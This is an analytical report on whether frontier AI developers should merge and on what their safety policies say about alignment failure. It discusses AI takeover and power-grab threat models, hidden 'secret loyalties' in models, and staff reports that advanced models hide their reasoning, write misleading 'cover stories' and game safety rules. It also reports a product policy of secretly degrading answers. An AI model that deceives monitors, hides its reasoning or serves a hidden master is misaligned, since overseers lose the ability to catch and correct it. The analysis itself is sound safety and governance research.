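Whoever controlled a merged company would have more power than the head of any frontier developer has today. The company would also have more for spies to steal, and it might abandon one of the two developers' approaches to alignment. These dangers could outweigh the benefits of a slower race.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the fullest analysis of the problem. It considers a more extreme case, in which a single project takes over all Western (in practice, American) work on AGI. Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether this would be good overall, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate too much power.

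A few mergers among today's developers would instead leave two or three competitors where there are now four or five. A co-author later suggested that this might be an improvement, writing in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a forum version of the analysis, that two projects are probably better than one and probably also better than six.

### Racing at home and with China

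Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and without the project, regulation might limit racing between companies anyway. A single project would also remove the reasons rivals have to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

Going from five developers to three might reduce racing only a little. In Gan's race model, most of the fall in risk comes when three developers become two.

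The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American computers could lengthen the US lead, which would let the United States slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months and Chinese developers in 18. If consolidation made the Americans 20% faster, they would get there in 10 months, and their lead would grow from six months to eight. If China also became 20% faster, it would get there in 15 months, and the lead would shrink to five. China would need to speed up by only 12.5% to cancel the gain.

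Forethought also worries that pausing at the crucial time would be politically harder for a project set up to beat China. This concern applies mainly to government-led projects. Two companies merging for their own reasons would give China less reason for alarm than a national drive to build AGI as soon as possible.

Some commenters on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* thought the analysis gave too little weight to racing. One expected regulation to go poorly and said rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, because someone would have to decide who may train which models. An author replied that several companies would still exist under such rules, which matters for the concentration of power. The author later wrote that further conversations had made them more worried about race dynamics.

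Another commenter thought the analysis had missed the most important point, that a single project would probably be much slower. Forethought treats slowness as a drawback because it could shrink the lead over China, but it is an advantage for someone who thinks alignment needs more time. The author called this position reasonable but didn't want bureaucracy to make a project less competent, because reducing the risk also takes competence.

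Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on another copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, also expected a slowdown. He argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and training, and that one large project would probably make worse decisions than the best of several competitors.

### How a company or government could escape control

The leading developers are only months apart, so their models are roughly equal. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how that could change once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If capability on some measure doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead is 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes the company about 90 times as capable.

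Police and armies might come to need AI to defend against AI, and only the leading developer's would be good enough. The developer could train that AI to obey its own chief executive instead of the government. It could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

A merger could make this more likely by removing the closest competitor. If the leader is one month ahead of the second company and four months ahead of the third, merging with the second raises its lead from one month to four.

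Another danger is what Forethought calls secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI serve its developer or a small group. For example, an AI that advises officials might subtly steer them towards decisions that benefit the company. Rivals are among the few outsiders with the skill to discover this. If each rival has a 40% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with five developers, since each has four rivals. That falls by about a quarter, to 64%, with three developers and to 40% with two. With only one developer, there are no rivals to expose it. However, racing can also increase the danger, because a chief executive in a close race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would prevent secret loyalties.

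Competition also gives other people access to powerful AI. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A company with no close rival could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. Two or three companies would probably still compete to sell good models, so this danger grows most when the last rival disappears.

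The government could also gain too much power. A president could deal more closely with one company than with five, and control it more easily. One reader of Cotra's essay thought government control was more likely than a company overpowering the state, and feared the executive branch would decide what values AI systems have and which models developers may release.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how such pressure might begin. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service, then declared the company a supply chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* cites the dispute as evidence that no predictable balance exists between AI companies and the state. Government pressure on one of several developers can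 leave the others independent, but if there were only one, the same pressure would reach all of America's frontier AI.

Separate companies can also be less independent than they seem. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* warns that a few firms could both own shares in most frontier developers and supply them, without any single deal counting as a takeover. Google's stake in Anthropic, for example, could make Anthropic a less independent check on Google.

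A human attempt to seize power could also help a misaligned AI take over. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the plan, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

### Fewer failures or fewer chances to succeed?

A critic commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compared building AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, where more projects mean more draws. The critic thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so one bad draw could be fatal even if another company already has an aligned AI. They would prefer a single, careful process that makes as few draws as possible and uses any aligned AI to improve the odds of the next one being aligned.

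An author replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. One responsible company could find an alignment method that works and share it, or prove that standard training produces dangerous AI. Either would change what every other company does.

Some invented numbers show what the two are disagreeing about. Suppose each developer uses its own alignment method, and each method has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others:

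| Developers | At least one method fails | Every method fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Having fewer developers is better if one misaligned AI is enough to destroy everyone, but worse if one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone. The author thinks the second case is closer to the truth for now, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world.

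Real methods don't fail independently, as they do in this calculation. If they did, going from five developers to three would look attractive, because a failure somewhere would become much less likely and the chance that every method fails would stay tiny. But as Cotra notes, developers are likely to train their AI systems in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one may exist in all of them. A merger also doesn't have to reduce the number of chances for a failure, since the merged company could train as many frontier models as the two did before.

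A merged company would probably use one method in all its products. If five equal companies each supplied a fifth of the world's AI agents, a merger of two could double the number of agents that a single flaw affects. The merged company would also have fewer differently trained models to check its own against.

The critics and authors also discussed nuclear fusion as an example of betting on one approach. One commenter said that supporters of the tokamak reactor design won most government funding for about half a century, which stopped most research on alternatives. Another estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs, many of which date from the 1960s. A third blamed fusion's slow progress on magnets and materials that weren't yet good enough. If that is right, pursuing more designs would have helped less.

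Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, so more researchers need access to the frontier. His example is from mid-2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Such objections would probably carry less weight if the critics couldn't switch to another company's product.

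Competition doesn't reliably reward safety, though. The critic who proposed the urn saw no race to the top among developers in 2024, and later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied. Many customers, including the critic, used those models anyway because they were more capable.

### A richer target for thieves

A merged company would have fewer systems to protect than two separate companies, and more money to protect them. But its models would be more tempting to steal. Forethought isn't sure which effect would be larger for a single Western project. It expects centralisation to do more to stop smaller groups from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to.

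In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the critic suggested that an attacker might have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's models. If there were three projects, each with a 33% chance of having its models stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. An author replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected the US government to be able to protect between two and five projects to a very high standard.

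Suppose four companies each have an independent 20% chance of having their model weights stolen, so there is a 59% chance of at least one theft. If two merge and the merged company's chance is still 20%, the overall chance falls to 49%. The merger makes a theft more likely only if it raises the merged company's chance above 36%. But a theft from the merged company might do more harm, because its models would probably be better.

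A merger's effect on security also depends on which companies merge. If spies can most easily get in through the least secure developer, a merger between two better-protected ones doesn't keep them out.

A larger organisation can also have more weak points. The author imagines three companies with 100 staff each becoming a national project with 1,000, any of whom might leak secrets. This is less of a worry for an ordinary merger, because private companies that merge are more likely to cut staff than to triple them, but the months when they connect their computer systems could still be risky.

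### New competitors

A merger stops helping once another company replaces the competitor it removed. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over three years, the number offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight. Most of these companies aren't close to having the most capable model, but their growing number shows how quickly others can enter the market.

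If a merged company slowed down, the developers of the best open-weight models would have time to catch up. Their models are only about four months behind and could catch up well before the end of a year-long pause. These developers are Chinese, so a merger between American companies wouldn't directly restrain them.

Researchers who dislike a merger could also leave and start a new company. jhallard, who worked at a frontier developer, writes that a handful of people can determine whether a developer is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. Many are already rich, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move to a rival. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government gradually takes over a reluctant developer, its best staff and customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company no longer at the frontier.

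If American AI became even more concentrated, other countries would have more reason to want their own developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) already proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

Reaching the frontier is still difficult. The OECD expects the barriers to entry to grow because chips, data and skilled staff are concentrated in a few companies. According to jhallard, Meta spent heavily on researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI and still hadn't rejoined the leaders by early 2026. Replacing a leading developer might therefore take more than a year, which could matter if dangerous AI is close.

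A merger can also strengthen a competitor without reducing the number of frontier developers, as happened when xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026 and gained a richer parent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the combined company was worth $1.25 trillion.

### Who would be in charge?

Whether a merger reduces risk could depend on who leads the merged company. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and their systems would cause a catastrophe with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The overall risk is 20%. The two more careful companies then merge and keep their combined two-thirds chance of being first. The overall risk falls to 16.7% if the merged company is as careful as the more careful of the two, but rises to 23.3% if it is only as careful as the other.

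Outsiders can't easily tell which company's leader is more careful. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, calls Demis Hassabis probably the least bad of the leading chief executives, but with low confidence. It expresses trust in none of them and favors a global halt over any plan that needs their consent. It also questions how much a leader's intentions matter, suggesting that if Sam Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft might replace him.

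DeepMind's early history may be a warning, because an attempt to avoid a race may have helped to start one. AI Impacts quotes Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then check their work without hurrying. But the book's supplement says that some people feared Hassabis enough to start frontier companies of their own.

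A government-led project would have the same problem. One commenter on Forethought's analysis feared that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them, and thought this risk outweighed every advantage of a single project.

### Safeguards for a merged company

Seven proposals would limit what a dominant developer could do with its power. Forethought suggests the first four, Cotra the next two and AI Impacts the last.

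| Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Let the project do only pre-training and safety testing, while other companies adapt and sell its models | The other companies could still race in the later stages of training |
| Make it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best | These may be no defence against the best |
| Make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power | Gives thieves more copies to steal, and nobody can recall a stolen copy |
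| Restrict its lobbying, advertising and investment in the media | A powerful company may be able to get the rules changed |
| Make it sell any model that it uses internally | Could force it to release a dangerous model or stop studying it |
| Train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls against secret changes | Works only if the company can align its models and outsiders can check |
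| Keep chip makers and other suppliers independent, so that they can refuse to help | Google already makes chips, rents out computers and trains models |

The first safeguard looks weaker than it did in 2024. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training of the shared model is now enough to produce an AI that automates AI research. If so, the companies that adapt the model could start a new race.

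Forethought admits that none of the plans it has seen is nearly strong enough, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. Competition restrains a company because customers can leave, but a written safeguard works only while someone is able and willing to enforce it. A merger that left two strong rivals would keep some of the restraint that competition provides.

Konwinski proposes counterbalancing the companies with a research commons, supported by public and charitable funding, where scientists could study frontier AI without working for a developer. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Its scientists might find flaws in a dominant company's methods, but they probably couldn't defend anyone against a much more capable AI.

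### When would consolidation lower the total risk?

The answer depends heavily on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought's authors put the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. One commenter argued that their conclusion depends entirely on this, because it matters less which people control a project if its AI will escape their control anyway. An author replied that even if the probability were much higher, centralisation could do harm by intensifying the race with China.

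As a rough illustration, suppose a merger reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk that a few people seize power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger lowers the total risk only when the original takeover risk is above 15%.

| Effect of consolidation | Takeover risk must be above |
|---|---|
| Cuts takeover risk by a fifth, adds 3 points to the risk of a power grab | 15% |
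| The same, but a new competitor soon halves the benefit | 30% |
| The same as the first row, but good safeguards limit the added risk to 1 point | 5% |
| One project: cuts takeover risk by two fifths, adds 10 points | 25% |

Amodei's estimated range of 10% to 25% includes the first threshold. The thresholds would halve for someone who considers a human dictatorship half as bad as an AI takeover. The Forethought paper says this comparison isn't obvious and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

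A merger between leading developers is therefore most likely to lower the total risk under these conditions:

- The takeover risk is high, and more time for safety work would reduce it substantially.
- The deal closes before AI becomes dangerous, and the merged company uses its lead to slow down.
- The more careful leadership takes charge, and outsiders can inspect its work and remove it.
- The company protects its models at least as well as the two companies did separately.
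- At least two capable competitors remain, but neither they nor any newcomer can overtake the merged company while it slows down.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Competitors need to be close enough to the merged company to check its power, but far enough behind to let it slow down. Cotra points out that keeping several companies level makes the race tighter and leaves less time for alignment. Embedded evaluators could ease this conflict because they can examine a company's models without racing against it.

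## What have developers said they will do if alignment fails?

A developer can publish a plan for alignment failure without merging with its rivals or reaching an agreement with them. Most leading developers already publish policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. These policies mostly commit a company to holding a model back until its safeguards are good enough. None of them covers what the company will do if its method for aligning superintelligence doesn't work.

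### The policies compared

A frontier safety policy lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and what the developer must do when a model reaches them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of how the company handles the most serious risks. The last column describes the 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

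| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | AI can automate AI research, and Anthropic can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability without good enough safeguards | A model reaches a "critical capability level" without adequate safeguards |
| What halts? | Development and release, but only in certain competitive situations | Release at High, development at Critical | Release, and possibly development |
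| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal review bodies |
| Who outside is told? | The public, in redacted reports every three to six months; sometimes outside reviewers | The public, when OpenAI releases a major model | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
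| What permits a restart? | A strong safety argument, or the loss of a significant lead | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Adequate safeguards |
| Do rivals change the duty? | Yes, they determine whether there is a duty to delay | Yes, OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Yes, Google DeepMind may follow the framework only if others adopt similar rules |

All three companies base the decision to halt mainly on what a model can do, so none of them would halt over a model that lies to its developers but is too weak to cause serious harm.

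OpenAI might consider a capable model safe enough even if it is misaligned. It lists five arguments it could make for a model's safety. Two are that the model follows human values or follows instructions. The other three don't require alignment: the model can't act alone, people and other AI systems would catch it misbehaving, or it lacks the access to do damage. These arguments may be reasonable for today's models, but they would be much weaker for a superintelligence.

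Google DeepMind comes closest to describing the point where such arguments fail. It set two warning levels for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. At the first level, a second program would monitor the model's written reasoning. The company said it was still researching what to do about models that could defeat this monitoring.

Other developers have promised less. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model with critical cyber or biological capabilities until it had reduced the risk, but the framework didn't cover misalignment. xAI's policy of August 2025 had an unusually precise but very lenient test for misalignment. A model could pass if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in the MASK benchmark. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no comparable policies, though both had signed a Chinese industry group's general safety commitments.

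### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It kept that basic promise for more than two years. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the next danger threshold or already had the safeguards required at that threshold.

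| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safety measures fall behind |
| October 2024 | It keeps the promise but no longer fixes its tests in advance, and tests every six months instead of three |
| March 2025 | It drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | It stops requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
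| February 2026 | It replaces the general promise with duties that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | It adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |
| July 2026 | It clarifies when AI has sped up AI research enough to trigger those duties |

Anthropic's main reason for the February rewrite is much the same as its later argument against pausing alone, which is that less careful developers would then set the pace. It admits that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for models that don't exist yet.

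A footnote in the 2024 version of the promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. That was an exception to a general duty, whereas under the current policy the duty itself exists only in certain situations. Critics consider this a massive change and argue that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant.

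The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to set out the model's main misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic therefore replaced the policy when it was close to having to meet one of the policy's hardest requirements. This doesn't prove that the company was trying to escape the requirement, and it published a report on Opus 4.6's risk of sabotage anyway.

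Anthropic's older rules were precise enough for it to tell when it had broken them. In October 2024, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late. Many of its safety goals are now in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments". It still promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

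### When Anthropic has to delay now

The duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. For example, if computing and better methods used to make training nine times more effective each year, the pace would have doubled when they made it 81 times more effective in a year.

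METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that this threshold may be close, although the policy measures capabilities more broadly. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI only stops progress from slowing down.

Once a model qualifies, Anthropic's duty depends on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
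|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon build such a model | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, is containing the risk | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No duty to delay |
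| It can't tell which situation applies | Use its best judgement |

The third row follows from the other conditions, though it isn't in the appendix. It would probably describe Anthropic's position if a model qualified today, because the leading developers are only a few months apart and Anthropic has no strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk. A race also puts the most pressure on safety in this situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when it doesn't have to.

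The delay in the first row can end before the safety work is finished, because it is required only while Anthropic has a significant lead. The policy doesn't define a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, needs eight months to make its safety argument, and considers a lead of two months or less insignificant. After three months its lead would shrink to two, and it could continue with five months of safety work still to do.

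At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a model is safe enough. But if the danger posed by rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trust a say in decisions where commercial pressure may be strongest. The protection is limited because the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

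Outsiders must review Anthropic's report on a highly capable model if the company has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. They have 30 days to comment and can publish criticism, but they can't block the model. At least 200 employees also see the full report.

Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires, as it did when it delayed pre-training until January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay, but Anthropic doesn't name a safety result that would end it. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also plans a new policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January. Anthropic may therefore have a clearer rule by the time it has to decide.

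### OpenAI's halt rule and its first test

OpenAI's written rule requires it to "halt further development" if a model reaches a Critical capability in biology or chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in AI self-improvement. The halt lasts until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

One sign of a Critical capability in self-improvement is an AI research scientist better than any human. The other is that OpenAI produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. The second sign would come late, because after three months at that pace the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

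OpenAI first faced the rule in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical capability in its upcoming Astra model. It has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its own tests, run with safeguards off, supported OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for both models.

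A Critical rating therefore didn't keep either model from customers. That doesn't necessarily violate the framework, which allows work to continue once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI writes the Critical standard and decides whether it has met that standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which should be as "non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, and the company's leaders can reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decision.

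*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the new framework better than the previous one but "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. One complaint is that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be in its safeguards. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but a company that accepts a 1% chance of failure and one that accepts 10% could both claim to have done so.

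OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has built or released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition keeps OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but OpenAI can still lower its standards in response to a careless competitor. OpenAI has to justify doing less than its usual duty, while Anthropic may have no duty to delay at all in a close race.

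The law now requires some disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new rules in California and the European Union, includes risk levels for losing control of a model and a process for reporting critical safety incidents. California requires large developers to report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The duty to report doesn't oblige a developer to stop training.

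### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Some people inside the companies doubt that safeguards will be ready in time. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is good evidence of a serious debate but can't show how many employees hold each view.

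The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get around a safety rule if cheating earns a higher score. Developers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

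Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The staff also discussed a middle course of keeping a company's best models for internal use and selling products or services based on them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model could still escape, help train a dangerous successor or sabotage safety research. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

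### What the chief executives said in November

Six days after that report, the leaders of both companies published essays on how to keep AI under control. One was the essay in which Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

This promise applies only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible. He doesn't mention that Anthropic could instead conclude that safe AI is possible in principle but its own methods don't work. That seems at least as likely, since researchers rarely prove that a problem has no solution.

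Amodei's promise is also hard to test because he doesn't explain the basis for his confidence. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job, a view Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Someone who holds this view could conclude from almost any failure that a company needs to work more carefully rather than stop.

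In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a different limit, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

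OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four, so lower is better. The score is convenient because developers can calculate it without designing a new test for every ability. But it doesn't measure alignment, and reinforcement learning might make a model much more dangerous without improving its score.

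Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the accounts of hidden reasoning are accurate, the most advanced models may already be near that limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's essay doesn't specify the limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty for breaking it would be.

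People also disagree about whether losing control would always be a failure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, recounts earlier reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. A plan for alignment failure would have to define failure, because an AI that made most important decisions but treated people well might count as a success under one view and a failure under the other.

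### What no developer has answered

Under current policies, a company with a dangerous model waits, improves its safeguards and then carries on. If its method for aligning superintelligence doesn't work at all, waiting helps only if someone finds a better one, which could take decades or never happen. The published plans don't cover this case. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies when a rival is close to success, not when OpenAI's own methods fail.

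None of the leading developers has publicly answered these questions:

- **What would show that the method had failed?** A bad test result might mean only that one model needs more training. A good one might mean that the model has learned to pass the test.
- **Who could order a stop with no planned end?** The policies assign decisions about particular models, but not about abandoning the attempt to build superintelligence.
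- **Would the company keep using the models it has?** They could help to find a new method, but if they are misaligned, their research may be unreliable or deliberately misleading.
- **What would happen to the model weights?** The company could delete them, lock them away or give them to someone else to study.
- **Whom would it warn, and how soon?** Rivals may be using a similar method and have the same problem without knowing it.
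- **What would happen to its staff, customers and computers?** If they simply moved to a competitor, they might speed up the work that the company had decided was too dangerous.

Anthropic says it leaves some of this open because AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will matter or which safeguards will work. That is a fair reason for not setting a precise test, but it doesn't explain why nobody has said who would decide or whom they would warn.

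## What should a published contingency plan contain, and would it lower risk?

Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable.

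A contingency plan for alignment failure would describe what the company itself would do if alignment failed. No leading developer has published one, but researchers have already proposed most of the parts. Publishing a plan would probably lower risk a little by itself. Evidence from banking suggests that plans help more when someone outside the company reviews them and can penalize the company for a bad one.

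### What to do as the danger grows

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for Magma, an imaginary developer within a few months of the frontier. Magma's only goal is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years.

Until AI triples the speed of research on AI software, Magma builds more capable models about as fast as it can, and lets safety work slow it by no more than about 5%. It spends most of its safety budget on preparation: warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and developing security that could stop the most capable states. Clymer reasons that models at this stage pose little extreme risk, and that slowing down wouldn't yet persuade anyone else to do the same. Most safety research may also happen late. If AI made researchers ten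 times faster for eight months, they would do more than six years' work.

Once AI has tripled the speed of software research, Magma's choice depends on its rivals:

| Situation | What Magma does |
|---|---|
| A coordinated pause is plausible | Always chooses the pause |
| A pause is unlikely, and Magma is among the leaders | Keeps going until it can safely hand its research to AI |
| A pause is unlikely, and rivals are about to leave Magma behind | "Self-destructs": spends much more on safety and accepts that rivals will overtake it |

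Clymer holds the last two rules only weakly, and one reader's estimates suggest the opposite. The reader thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the major players would listen if the leading company shut down because its AI had done something the company couldn't contain. They expected everyone to ignore a shutdown by a company that was already behind. Clymer argues that the leader should carry on because it can still self-destruct later, while a company six months behind may have only a few months of influence left.

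Waiting also has a downside. A reader on Redwood Research's blog described a war game in which the players shut down one developer after its alignment work had at least partly failed. The shutdown eased the race and alarmed the other developers, but it was "too little too late". By then, AI was doing so much of the safety research that the extra human researchers hardly mattered.

Developers may already have passed Clymer's threshold. Clymer expected that tripling the speed of software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast this autumn as a year earlier, on well-specified tasks. If they have passed it, the advice to build quickly no longer applies, and the part of the plan Clymer found hardest to write now does. Clymer describes the plan as a rough playbook that is "not meant to be enforceable",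 but a published plan would need exact triggers and named decision-makers.

### How much time and support there is

The right response also depends on how many people are willing to help. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out five situations, from the most political will to the least:

| Plan | Who acts | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
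| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Whatever the team can get |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgements about how far time and effort would help, so the gap between them matters more than either figure. Some of the gap may not come from the extra time, since governments that could cooperate for ten years would probably also be better at noticing danger.

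If the estimates are roughly right, small changes in political will are valuable. A published plan that made plan A five percentage points more likely and plan E five points less likely would cut takeover risk by 3.4 points. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into plans C and D, which depend on companies' leaders and staff. That fits the present race, in which no leading developer is more than a few months ahead.

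The AI Futures Project published "Plan A" in July 2026. In it, the United States and China jointly monitor nearly all AI chips and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) defends writing such an ambitious plan by citing the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, so the people who already have a plausible plan get to shape it. A developer's plan could be useful in the same way if it included what the company would ask governments to do.

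A plan also needs fallbacks. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and says the whole plan fails if any one of them fails. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. By contrast, three independent approaches that each had a 60% chance of working would give a 94% chance that at least one worked.

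### Planning with other organisations

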